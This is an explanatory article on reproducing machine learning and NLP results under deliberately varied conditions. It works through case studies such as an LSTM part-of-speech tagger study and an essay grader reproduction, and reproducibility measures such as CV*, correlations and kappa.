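# Reproducing machine learning results under varied conditions

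## What a reproduction under varied conditions is

Reproducing a machine learning result means repeating a published experiment and comparing the outcome with the published one. Researchers often try to keep everything as close to the original as they can. In a reproduction under varied conditions, they deliberately change something, such as the test data, a component of the system or the scoring method, to see whether the result still holds. Most studies described this way come from natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, but the idea applies wherever people compare trained systems by their scores.

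Part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, give a simple case. In *Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging...*, Plank, Søgaard and Goldberg (2016) compared an LSTM with two older statistical models, the hidden Markov model (HMM) and the conditional random field (CRF), on 22 languages that shared a coarse set of 17 tags. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sentence in order and carries information from word to word. The version that read both words and characters averaged 96.1% accuracy, against 94.6% for the HMM and 94.3% for the CRF.

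A tagger for Czech or Finnish may also need to mark features such as case or gender, which can raise the number of tags from seventeen to hundreds. Horsmann and Zesch (2017), in *Do LSTMs really work so well for PoS tagging?*, ran the published LSTM code with its training settings unchanged on 27 other corpora in 21 languages, with tagsets of 12 to 1,574 labels. The LSTM beat both a CRF and an HMM on 26 of the 27. The exception was Polish, where the LSTM scored 91.2% and the CRF 95.5%. The LSTM's lead grew with the size of the tagset, with each extra hundred tags lowering its accuracy by an average of 0.35 points, compared with 0.45 for the other two models. On a full-sized Czech corpus, the LSTM scored 1.5 points below a published tagger built for Czech.

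The term "reproduction under varied conditions" comes from *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021). Such a reproduction involves "deliberate variation of one or more aspects of system and/or measurement". In a reproduction under same conditions, researchers instead recreate or reuse a system and its evaluation as exactly as possible and compare the results. No rerun is perfect, because software libraries change and original authors forget to record details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). These accidental differences make a rerun worse, but they don't make it a study under varied conditions.

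### A property of measurements

Belz and colleagues took the distinction between repeatability and reproducibility from metrology, the science of measurement. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the field's standard dictionary, defines precision as how closely values agree when the same or similar objects are measured repeatedly. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, instrument and place stay the same and the measurements are taken a short time apart. Reproducibility is precision when some of those conditions differ.

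*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) collects seven weighings of a torc (neck ring) in the British Museum, ranging from 87.2 to 92 grams. Both weighings at 92 grams seem to predate a treatment in 1991, when conservators scraped off dirt and put the torc in acid. The other five lie between 87.2 and 88.1 grams, and two of those, taken by the same person on the same pocket scale, differ by 0.1 grams. Reproducibility here means how closely the weighings agree under particular conditions, and is not a property of the torc itself.

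The formal version says the same thing. A measurement $M_i$ takes a quantity to be measured $m$ (accuracy, for instance), an object $O$ (a trained system), a time $t_i$ and a set of conditions $C_i$, and returns a value $v_i$. Then

$$R(M_1, \dots, M_n) = \text{Precision}(v_1, \dots, v_n)$$

$R$ is repeatability if all the $C_i$ are identical, and reproducibility if at least one differs. A condition is any attribute of the measurement that could change the value. For a machine learning experiment, the conditions include the code, the training environment, the test set, the implementation of the metric and the team that ran it.

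Under these definitions, calling a paper reproducible is meaningful only if the claim specifies which score and which conditions, since a paper may report dozens of scores. Reproducibility is also a matter of degree, though people usually want a yes or a no.

In *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP* (2022), Belz separates three questions about a reproduction: how easily one can recreate the system, how similar the scores are, and whether the same claims still stand. She points out that the metrological view covers only the scores. It therefore fits the tagger case poorly, because Horsmann and Zesch were testing a claim, and nobody expects a score on 17 tags to be reproduced on 1,574.

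### Value, finding, conclusion

*Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing* (Cohen, Xia and colleagues, 2018) has the more useful scheme for claims, which divides them into values, findings and conclusions. A value is a measured or calculated number. A finding is a relationship between values, such as one classifier scoring higher than another. A conclusion is a broader statement that a paper's authors infer from the findings. Any of the three can fail to reproduce even when another reproduces.

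They show this with one of their own papers, which compared how often negation ("no", "not") occurs in biomedical journal articles and in doctors' notes about intensive care patients. They chose their own work to avoid punishing colleagues who share data, and they admit that this biases the analysis. The night before presenting the paper, one of them was copying a search pattern onto a slide and noticed that it stopped at the first negation in each line. The clinical notes had one word per line, so their counts were right. The journal articles had one paragraph per line, so the program had counted at most one negation per paragraph. The code and data were public, and the recount took about two minutes.

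| Level | Published | After the fix | Reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value: negations per 10,000 words, journal articles | 31 | 53 | No |
| Value: the same, clinical notes | 111 | 111 | Yes |
| Finding: counts in journal articles follow a normal distribution | Yes | No | No |
| Finding: journal articles contain fewer negations than clinical notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion: negation is distributed differently in the two kinds of text | Yes | Yes | Yes |

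The conclusion held partly because it was modest. Clinical notes had about 3.6 times as many negations as journal articles before the bug fix and about 2.1 times as many after it. A claim that negation is over three times as common in clinical text would not have held. Whether a claim reproduces therefore depends a good deal on how it is worded.

The accuracies in the tagger study could not be expected to match the original ones. The finding that the LSTM scores higher than the CRF and the HMM held on every corpus except the Polish one. The conclusion that an LSTM is a good default tagger for any language held with a reservation. For languages with very large tagsets, Horsmann and Zesch still recommend hand-made dictionaries of word forms for the best accuracy.

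### Why the words confuse

Other people use the same words differently, sometimes in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose main results another team has obtained. According to a presentation from the publishers' association STM (2017), a paper earned "Results Replicated" if the other team had used some of the original authors' code or data, and "Results Reproduced" if it had used none. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains that ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, after the US standards body NISO recommended that it follow usage outside computing.

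Another common scheme is a grid that Kirstie Whitaker proposed in 2017 and Patrick Schloss adopted for microbiome research a year later.

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| **Same code** | Reproducible | Replicable |
| **Different code** | Robust | Generalisable |

The grid is harder to apply when one study falls into two of its categories. Horsmann and Zesch ran the original LSTM code on new data, which tests whether the result is replicable, but they wrote their own CRF tagger, so that side of the comparison belongs under "generalisable". They call the whole exercise a replication. Rougier and colleagues, quoted by Belz and colleagues, define reproducing as running the same software on the same input and replicating as writing new software. Under these definitions, running the old LSTM code on new corpora is neither.

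The grid also has no place for a change in the evaluation. Changing the metric, or recruiting different people to judge the outputs, may well reverse the result, but the grid still puts the study in the top left corner if the code and data are the same. The terms "same conditions" and "varied conditions" avoid this problem because a condition can be anything, provided the researcher states which ones changed. That list of changes is a safer guide to what a study did than the term in its title.

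### Is exact repetition worth the trouble?

In 2007, sixteen machine learning researchers wrote that reproducibility would be easy to achieve if everyone shared their full code. Chris Drummond, of the National Research Council Canada, replied in *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (2009) that this would achieve only replicability, a "poor cousin" of reproducibility. He distinguished the two this way: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them."

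Drummond's example is the speed of light. In the 1670s Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io shifted with the Earth's position in its orbit, and he explained this by light taking time to cross the extra distance. Many astronomers instead attributed the shifts to Jupiter's orbit and interactions among its moons. Most accepted Rømer's explanation only after 1729, when James Bradley found shifts in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light could account for. Drummond thinks Bradley's experiment persuaded people because it had almost nothing in common with Rømer's. Timing Io again in the same way would not have ruled out the other explanations. He argues that agreement between experiments is stronger evidence the more they differ, so exact repetition provides the weakest evidence. He saw little use for it beyond catching fraud, and he did not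 think fraud common enough to justify the work that archiving and checking everyone's code would impose on authors and reviewers.

The habit he objected to has lasted. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* describes a tendency over three decades to equate reproducibility with re-computation, and rejects this view as too narrow.

Good evidence supports Drummond's side. Çöltekin (2020), in *Verification, Reproduction and Replication of NLP Experiments*, reran a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, on 90 collections of annotated text. With the published code, seed and data split, the scores matched the published ones exactly. With ten other seeds, the published score fell outside the range of new scores for 21 of the 90 collections. With ten random divisions into training and test data, it fell inside the range for only 33. A user could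 therefore learn very little from the exact match about how well the parser would do.

Still, Drummond undersold repetition. Cohen and colleagues answer him with the negation study. When two trainees tried to rerun it, they found that two data files were missing from the public archive, and one of them found a bug in the calculation of how far the annotators agreed. So repetition catches honest mistakes as well as fraud. This evidence is a little weaker than they make it sound, because both trainees missed another bug, which changed a published value from 31 to 53, and the author found it only when he reread his own code.

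Belz makes the stronger reply that to know what a change did, one has to know how much the score varies when nothing changes. If repeated scores vary by some amount under identical conditions and by a larger amount under varied ones, only the difference between the two amounts estimates the effect of the change. Her own data include a case where ignoring the first amount would mislead. Vajjala and Rama had published a score of 0.726 for a program that grades essays by language learners. Four other teams set out to repeat the experiment, and their first attempts gave 0.680, 0.680, 0.680 and 0.681. If a fifth team had skipped the rerun, tested the program on new essays and got 0.68, it would have blamed the new essays for a drop that the other teams got without making that change.

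These positions conflict less than they seem to. In Drummond's example, the two experiments agree. When a very different experiment gives the same answer, a missing rerun does little harm, because two unrelated set-ups are unlikely to go wrong in the same direction. When the answers disagree, only a rerun can separate the effect of the change from a failure to set up the experiment properly. The tagger study includes both situations. Horsmann and Zesch deliberately avoided the original corpora and so had no baseline. This hardly matters for the 26 corpora where the LSTM won, but for Polish it leaves open whether the language, the small training sample of 50,000 words or something in the set-up caused the different result. Since nobody knows beforehand whether the results will agree, it is prudent to do the rerun and treat it as calibration, though Drummond is right that it adds little as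 confirmation.

### How often researchers have done it

Belz and colleagues also counted the reproduction papers published in NLP by 2021. They searched the main archive of NLP papers for titles containing "reproduc" or "replica", kept 35 papers after inspection, and added 32 from other sources. In the reruns under the same conditions, they found 513 scores that they could compare with an original. Of these, 77 (15%) were identical to the original. (The review gives the figure as 14.03%, which comes from dividing by 549 and so includes 36 attempts that yielded no score.) Of the remaining 436, 258 were worse than the original and 178 were better. About a quarter of the differences exceeded 5%.

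Belz and colleagues list nine studies that reproduced six original papers under varied conditions. The results of three papers held up: the LSTM tagger, a model that learns grammar from unlabelled text, and a method for reusing a pretrained language model to classify texts. The other three did worse: a tagger for Alsatian, the essay grader, and a technique for matching word representations across languages. Three teams tested the essay grader and two tested the word-matching technique, so three of the nine studies confirmed the original result and six found a weaker one. With numbers this small, neither ratio is strong evidence of how well NLP results in general hold up under varied conditions. Belz and colleagues also expected lower scores here, because later researchers try more languages and datasets, while the original authors may have picked the ones that worked.

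The search kept the number down because it could find only papers labelled as reproductions. Belz and colleagues also excluded papers that apply an existing method to a new language, dataset or domain without controlling for the other conditions. Such papers are common, so this rule removed a lot of material, but it is hard to see how a study without such control could show why a result held or failed. If a team applies a published method to a new language using its own preprocessing and tuning, and the score falls, the language is only one of several things that changed.

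For *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (2025), Thomson, Reiter and colleagues surveyed 149 NLP and machine learning researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024, using the same questions. In 2024, 120 respondents had tried to recreate some part of other people's research in the past five years. Three of them always got broadly the same results and 47 frequently did (42% in total). Of the 82 who had tried to recreate their own earlier work, 76 always or frequently succeeded. Almost all respondents (97%) thought that work in their field should be easy to recreate, but only 9% were happy with how the field handles this.

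Answers to individual questions showed almost no statistically significant change between the two rounds. When the survey team grouped the answers, they found significant increases in reproduction activity and in awareness of the issue, but not in the steps researchers take to make their own work easier to reproduce. People who care about reproducibility are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true level of activity is probably lower. The questions also did not separate reruns from studies that change something on purpose, so we cannot tell from the survey how common varied-condition work has become since 2021. Of the 120 respondents who had tried to recreate someone else's research, 44 had been unsure how to compare and analyse the results, a problem relevant to both kinds of study.

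## Choosing the claim and the conditions to vary

A paper's headline claim usually covers far more than its experiments do. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni discusses the published claim that cleanliness makes moral judgments less severe. On his strict reading, the experiment showed something only about undergraduates at Plymouth who saw 40 words related to cleanliness and rated six particular moral dilemmas on a 21-point scale. Repeating it with other words and dilemmas would justify a somewhat wider claim, and a few hundred more studies that vary everything else might justify the headline. A reproduction under varied conditions changes one or more of these features, so the researcher has to know which conditions the original tested.

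Plank and colleagues compared taggers on a shared set of 17 tags, but someone who has no tagger for their language would like to read the result as advice to use an LSTM. With that reader in mind, Horsmann and Zesch tested a claim broader than the original result but narrower than the advice, that the LSTM still scores higher when the tagset is much finer.

To state the claim, the researcher writes down the systems compared, the task, the languages or kinds of text, the amount of training data, the measure, and whether the LSTM must win on every corpus or only on average. In Horsmann and Zesch's scores, the LSTM beats the CRF by 1.6 points on average over the 27 corpora but loses on Polish. That loss refutes only the claim that the LSTM always wins.

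### Which conditions can change

*QRA++* (Belz, 2025), a framework for measuring how closely repeated experiments agree, lists 22 properties of an evaluation. Eleven apply to any evaluation, and the other eleven only to evaluation by human raters. Belz took 18 of them from the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a questionnaire for documenting human evaluations, and added the test dataset, the metric, its implementation and the run-time environment. She wanted the smallest set for which two experiments that match on every property should give the same outcome. She acknowledges that her choice of properties has no objective basis yet, and treats the list as a way to set how strict a comparison is.

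Belz doesn't divide the properties by their role in a claim, but Yarkoni's definition of fixed and random factors gives a way to do it. A fixed factor must stay the same for a repeat to count as the same study. A random factor can vary without changing the research question. For each property, then, one can ask what would follow if it changed and the result disappeared: would the claim be wrong, or would it simply not apply? For a claim of the form "system A writes more fluent summaries than system B", a reasonable sorting is this:

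| If the property changes, the claim... | Properties |
|---|---|
| no longer applies | task; type of input; type of output; quality criterion (here fluency); whether the evaluation judges the text itself or its effect on something else |
| should still hold | test dataset; number of items; implementation of the metric; run-time environment; whether raters see one system's output at a time or several; number of raters; whether the authors are among them; their training; the platform that collects responses; quality checks; type of rating scale; exact question; form of the response (a score, a ranking, agreement with a statement) |
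| may or may not apply, depending on its wording | metric; objective or subjective assessment; raters' expertise; other characteristics of the raters |

Changing the raters can lead to disagreement over whether a study still tests the original claim. Student raters can fairly test the claim that a program's intensive care reports are readable, but not the claim that nurses find them useful.

The list leaves out how people build the systems, because Belz restricts the framework to evaluation. For a trained system, the list also needs at least the training data and its size, the code, the settings and the random seed. For a large language model (LLM), it also needs the prompt, the model version and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Most of these belong in the "should still hold" row, since hardly anyone means to claim that a method works only with one seed. They can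 still matter a great deal. Belz and colleagues report that results have depended on the threshold for treating a word as rare, how ties are handled and whether the code ignores capitalization. In Belz's later comparison of eight runs of the essay grader, four runs with the same test data and seed agreed on the ranking of 71% of system pairs, compared with 56% for four runs that differed in both.

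### The tagger study as a design

Here is the list of changes for Horsmann and Zesch.

| Condition | Their choice | Kept or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Task and measure | part-of-speech tagging, accuracy | Kept |
| LSTM code and training settings | the published ones | Kept |
| Tagset | 12 to 1,574 tags instead of 17 | Changed, to test the claim |
| Corpora | 27 from outside the original collection | Changed, to get fresh data |
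| Languages | 21 instead of 22 | Changed with the corpora |
| Amount of data | 50,000 words drawn at random from each corpus | Changed, to make the corpora comparable |
| Rival taggers | a new CRF; HunPos, an off-the-shelf HMM | Changed |
| Word vectors (numerical representations of words) | trained on 15 million words of web text per language | Changed |

This design is good in several respects. The system under test stayed the same while the tagset varied widely. Horsmann and Zesch tried every combination of their CRF features on all the corpora and kept the one that did best overall, while the LSTM ran with its default settings. They chose the CRF's features using the same data on which they report its scores, which gives the CRF a small unfair advantage. It is therefore hard to attribute the LSTM's wins to a poorly tuned CRF. The sample size also put the LSTM at a disadvantage, since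 Plank and colleagues had named 60,000 words as the minimum it needed.

The extra finding, that the LSTM's advantage grows with tagset size, is the weak point. Horsmann and Zesch could not set tagset size, because each corpus came with its own tags. Of their ten corpora with more than 600 tags, six are Slavic. The LSTM leads the CRF by an average of about 3.5 points on those six and 1.8 on the other four (Icelandic, French, Finnish and Hungarian). Czech and Finnish have almost the same number of tags, 1,574 and 1,573, but the leads are 4.6 and 1.3 points. French appears twice, with 29 tags and with 992, and the leads are 0.6 and 0.5 points. The two Swedish corpora do fit the trend (0.4 points with 25 tags, 1.5 with 153). Still, some of the growth probably comes from Slavic languages or particular corpora rather than from tagset size.

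They could have isolated the effect of the tagset by training each tagger twice on the same sentences, once with the fine tags and once with the original 17. They mapped every tagset by hand onto those 17 tags to describe the corpora, but they report tagging results only for the fine tags.

### One change at a time, or several crossed

Changing one condition at a time makes a different result easier to explain, but unnoticed changes can accompany the intended one. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on LLMs, gives the example of comparing cultures by prompting a model in Chinese and in English. The language changes along with the culture, and the prompts may also differ in length.

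To build GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test of mathematical reasoning, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school problems from the public set GSM8K into templates and made 50 new versions of each with other names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and they concluded that LLMs do not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new numbers were also larger than the old ones. They retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant drop in 8. For 4 of those 8, the drop was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers.

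Changing one thing at a time cannot show whether the effect of one change depends on another. A crossed design can, because it runs every combination. Horsmann and Zesch also ran the taggers on three corpora at or near full size. For Czech, the LSTM's lead over the CRF fell from 4.6 points on the small sample to 1.7 with a million words of training data. For German it fell from 1.6 to 1.1, and for one of the Swedish corpora from 1.5 to 0.7. The test sets differed, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that the advantage on fine tagsets is largest when data are scarce, which a study that varied only the tagset would have missed.

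*DEPART* (2026), a study of how evenly LLMs perform across languages, tests 7 models across about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. One factor it examines is how many pieces a model's tokenizer splits a word into. Tokenizers from different families handicap different languages, so this factor has opposite effects in different models, and its average effect across models is close to zero. A study of only one model would find such an effect and could easily mistake it for a general one.

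With $k$ changes that are each either made or not made, a full cross, which tests every combination, takes $2^k$ runs, while making the changes one at a time takes $k+1$, including the same-conditions rerun. For five changes, that means 32 runs or 6. A reasonable compromise is to make the changes one at a time and add one run that makes them all together. If the total difference is close to the sum of the separate differences, the changes probably don't interact much. If it isn't, the researcher can use any remaining runs to test combinations of changes.

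### Languages and datasets as a sample

Suppose that people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results will hold up with new participants as long as the words stay the same, but both are wrong about nouns and verbs in general, because the experimenters treated the people as a sample but not the words. Coleman proposed this thought experiment in 1964, and Clark used it in 1973 to describe what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, tests that account for only one of the two samples give false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Yarkoni argues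 that psychologists still make this mistake with stimuli, tasks and research sites.

In machine learning the forgotten sample is usually the datasets or the languages. Let $L$ be the number of languages and $n$ the number of test items in each. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true lead from one language to another, and $\sigma^2$ the variance that comes from individual items. The variance of the average lead is then

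$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\tau^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Ln}.$$

Testing on more items shrinks only the second term. If the leads differ a lot between languages, the only remedy is more languages.

The LSTM tagger's lead over the CRF tagger has a standard deviation of about 1.75 points across the 27 corpora. If the corpora were a random sample, a 95% interval for the average lead would run from about 0.9 to 2.3 points. Each accuracy is measured on 50,000 words, so using more words per corpus would hardly narrow the interval.

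The 21 languages were not a random sample, however. Eighteen are Indo-European. Horsmann and Zesch mostly used corpora available online, and they left out Chinese and Japanese because those languages do not put spaces between words. The result applies fairly well to European languages with a free tagged corpus but provides little evidence about Thai. The selection is not really a fault, since nobody has a list of all languages with tagged corpora to sample from, but the stated scope should match it.

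GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 new questions come from only 100 templates, so Długosz and colleagues gave each template its own baseline difficulty in the statistical model and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates. They detected a drop in 8 of 20 models. The other 12 may also reason less well on new versions, because a drop of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original questions.

Not every condition needs this treatment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and prompt wordings as samples but models and temperatures as fixed, because researchers choose their models on purpose and don't want to generalise to other models. That is right for the claim "this model makes a good judge", but a claim about what LLMs can do, such as the one Mirzadeh and colleagues drew, requires treating the models as a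 sample too. Repeated outputs from one model are also a sample, though they don't show how results vary across models. A single output per prompt mixes up the effect of the prompt with chance, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues.

Three datasets that agree with a claim are very weak evidence that it holds for datasets in general. If $n$ randomly drawn datasets all agree with the claim, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 63% for three datasets, 26% for ten, and 11% for 27. With one failure in 27, as in the tagger study, the bound is about 16%.

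Picking conditions by hand makes sense for a claim that something always holds, because one counterexample refutes it and the researcher should look where one is likely. For a claim about what usually happens, hand-picked hard cases will make the method look worse than it is, and convenient ones will make it look better.

### Mild and severe changes

Drummond argues that agreement counts for more when the experiments differ more, which favors severe changes. But failure under a severe change is weak evidence against the original claim. If the LSTM had done badly on unsegmented Chinese text, few people would have held it against that claim, because splitting text into words is a different task. Under a mild change, success adds little support, but failure is damaging because the authors surely expected their result to survive it.

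This makes mild changes attractive to a sceptic, provided that they are mild for the system and not only for us. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, had GPT-4 count how often "mango" appeared in lists of mangoes and peaches. With 20 items in the list, it was right 48% of the time when the question came before the list and 76% when the list came first. With the question first, replacing the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48% to 30%. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so sampling error on the lists cannot explain the gaps. Newer models may well count better, but Ball and colleagues are right that intuitions from dealing with people are an unreliable guide to which changes are harmless, and the changes to names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic are another example.

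Where possible, it is better to test a condition at several levels rather than one. In the counting test, for example, accuracy with the original question fell from 89% for lists of 10 items to 12% for lists of 30. Testing several levels shows roughly where a claim stops holding and avoids arguments about whether the chosen change was fair.

### Writing the prediction down

All these choices make it easy to pick a convenient result afterwards. Lin describes the usual temptation with LLMs, whose output is so easy to generate that a researcher can try dozens of prompts and temperatures and report only the combination that gave a significant effect. Careful researchers face a version of this problem too. Długosz and colleagues first fitted each statistical model once and found 10 models with a significant drop. Several fits had failed, and their reviewers asked for more checks, so they switched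 to resampling and found 8. They rightly report both analyses, but someone who wanted a larger or smaller number could have reported only the analysis that gave it.

A written prediction should include the claim and its scope, the table of what stays and what changes, the expected direction of the result, and the result that would count as failure. Researchers can still look for other patterns. Horsmann and Zesch present the growing advantage on larger tagsets as an additional finding, which is a fair label for a pattern that turned up in the data. If they had predicted it, they would also have needed to say whether they expected it within a language or only across languages. The two French corpora would have been an obvious place to check.

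### A current menu of changes

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, ran a reproducibility challenge in 2026. Participants chose a published paper and re-examined it under one or more of four themes: baselines, ablation, generalizability, and benchmarking and evaluation (BlackboxNLP, 2026). The organisers welcomed negative results on all four as evidence of where a claim stops holding.

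Generalizability means trying the method on other models, on other tasks or with other software tools to test the scope of a claim. Most of what Horsmann and Zesch did falls under it. In benchmarking and evaluation, participants add other metrics or ask people whether the method is of practical use. This also mainly tests scope, by checking whether the claim holds for more than one measure, but it can weaken a claim more than testing on a new dataset can. If a method scores well on a metric and people find it useless, the metric was probably a poor stand-in for what the researchers cared about.

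Testing a method against a stronger baseline helps show whether the method caused the reported gain or the original baseline was badly tuned. In interpretability research, a trivial baseline can seriously undermine a claim. The organisers cite work in which standard methods gave plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights.

Ablation, removing or replacing parts of a system to see which of them matter, also tests the explanation. Horsmann and Zesch did some ablation by running four versions of the LSTM. On Czech, the version that read only words scored 79.4%, the one that read only characters 81.0%, and the one that read both 85.8%. The full version from Plank and colleagues, which also learns during training to predict how frequent the next word is, scored 87.7%. It was the best of the four on every corpus except Polish, where it fell behind the CRF while the version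 without the frequency task matched the CRF's 95.5%. So Polish itself is probably not hard for an LSTM tagger, and the first things to check are the frequency task and that particular training run.

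## Deciding in advance how agreement will be measured

People can disagree about whether the same scores show that a result held up, so a written prediction should also say how to measure agreement. The best-documented case is Vajjala and Rama's essay grader, which places essays on a European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They tested it on 2,267 essays in German, Italian and Czech. Four teams repeated the experiment in 2020 for REPROLANG, a shared task on reproducing NLP results. The organisers chose which tables to reproduce but, as Belz and colleagues note in their 2021 review, let each team decide what counted as success.

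One variant of the program uses only word sequences. Vajjala and Rama reported a weighted F1 of 0.721 for it on the three languages combined, while the four teams' first attempts gave 0.603, 0.605, 0.606 and 0.606. Weighted F1 measures how well the program identifies the essays at each level, then averages the results, weighted by the number of essays at each level.

Arhiliuc, Mitrović and Granitzer (2020), in *Language Proficiency Scoring*, reported "a significant difference" from the original results that they could not explain. Caines and Buttery (2020), in *REPROLANG 2020*, found their results "broadly in line" with the original, and Huber and Çöltekin (2020), in *Reproduction and Replication*, wrote that theirs mostly agreed with it. Bestgen (2020), in *Reproducing Monolingual, Multilingual and Cross-Lingual CEFR Predictions*, got 0.720 on a second computer set-up, and confirmed some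 of the paper's claims while rejecting others. Belz and colleagues count only the first as a verdict of failure, although Arhiliuc and colleagues called the multilingual experiment a success because one model for all three languages did almost as well as separate models.

The teams were partly answering different questions. Arhiliuc and colleagues put more weight on the numbers, and the others on whether the program behaved in broadly the same way. Either question is reasonable, as long as the team picks it before seeing the scores. Huber and Çöltekin also point out that Vajjala and Rama stated no explicit conclusions, so each team had to guess which claims to test.

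### CV*, a measure for single scores

In *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, Belz, Popović and Mille (2022) proposed replacing such verdicts with a number that measures how closely the scores agree, a method they called QRA. Belz later extended it, as QRA++, to four kinds of result: single scores, sets of scores, labels, and findings that one system beats another.

For single scores, the measure is CV*. It starts from the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and corrects it twice for small samples. For $n$ scores with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$,

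$$\mathrm{CV}^* = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|}, \qquad s^*=\frac{s}{c_4(n)}, \qquad c_4(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}\;\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n-1)/2)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The first correction divides by $c_4(n)$ because the standard deviation of a small sample is on average too low; $c_4$ is 0.798 for two scores and 0.965 for eight. The second correction multiplies the whole ratio by $1+1/(4n)$.

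Suppose one group of raters gives a system an average of 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a second group gives it 3.85.

1. Shift the scale so that it starts at 0. The scores become 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Take the mean, 3.28, and the standard deviation, $0.86/\sqrt{2}=0.608$.
3. Divide the standard deviation by 0.798, which gives 0.762.
4. Divide by the mean, which gives 0.2324, and multiply by 1.125 and by 100. CV* is 26.14.

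Without the shift, CV* would be 20.03. The shift ensures that the same ratings get the same CV* on a scale from 1 to 5 as on one from 0 to 4. In Belz's 2021 example, two clarity ratings of a football report generator, 5.64 and 6.30 out of 7, have a CV* of 10.98 before the shift and 13.19 after it.

With only two scores, the formula collapses into something much simpler. Since $s=|v_1-v_2|/\sqrt{2}$ and $c_4(2)=\sqrt{2/\pi}$,

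$$\mathrm{CV}^* = 100\cdot 1.125\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\cdot\frac{|v_1-v_2|}{m}\approx 99.7\,\frac{|v_1-v_2|}{m}.$$

For two scores, CV* is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean (here $0.86/3.28$, or 26.2%). Most reproductions consist of one original and one rerun, so most published CV* values can be read as relative differences.

A CV* from two scores gives very little idea of the spread that further repeats would show. For the football reports, Belz's 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from −2.75 to 3.92, although a standard deviation cannot be negative. An exact interval for normally distributed scores runs from about 0.2 to 15, on a scale only six points long. Belz recommends using at least three scores, and the same number under identical and varied conditions when comparing the two.

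### Accuracy or error rate

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.91 in the original study and 0.87 in the repeat, which gives a CV* of about 4.5. Expressed as error rates, the same results are 0.09 and 0.13, and CV* is about 36. The difference is 0.04 in both cases, but CV* divides the spread by the mean, which falls from 0.89 to 0.11.

In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) reran programs that write text with a requested topic, sentiment or absence of toxicity. The share of non-toxic outputs rose from 90.7% to 96.9% for one program and from 95.7% to 99.9% for an extended version of it. The published CV* values are 6.6 and 4.3, so the extended version looks more reproducible. The share of toxic outputs fell from 9.3% to 3.1% for the first program and from 4.3% to 0.1% for the extended version. CV* calculated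 from these shares is about 100 and 190, so the extended version looks less reproducible.

Belz and colleagues present CV* as comparable across studies because multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change it. But reversing the scale or moving its zero point does. This affects human ratings too. If the raters in the first example had scored how bad the text was, CV* would have been 119 instead of 26.

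A CV* threshold means little unless the plan also says whether the score measures success or error. Averaging CV* over accuracy and an error-like measure, such as perplexity (how badly a language model predicts a text), mixes numbers that aren't comparable. Systems close to a perfect score will also look reproducible almost whatever happens. It is safer to report the difference in points next to CV*, and to measure whichever of success or error matters to the claim. For a toxicity filter, that is surely the toxic outputs that get through.

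### Sets of scores, labels and rankings

When each experiment scores several systems, QRA++ compares the sets of scores using three common correlation coefficients. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ does the same with ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of system pairs that both experiments put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All three run from −1 to 1. For more than two experiments, Belz averages $r$ and $\rho$ over the pairs of experiments and adds Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 to 1.

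A drop that affects all systems equally doesn't change a correlation, which is useful if the test data have changed. For example, new image test sets lowered every classifier's accuracy but largely preserved the ranking. But a correlation over a handful of systems is weak evidence. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated experiments will produce the same ranking one time in six.

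For labels, such as judgments that a translation is good or bad, QRA++ treats each experiment as a single rater and measures agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa is $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two experiments each call 90 of 100 translations good and give the same label to 90 of them. Their scores are identical, so CV* is 0. But chance alone would give 82 matches, so kappa is only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance and can compare more than two experiments. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeats a human evaluation of a tool for finding translation errors, uses CV* for the tool's precision and alpha for the raters' labels.

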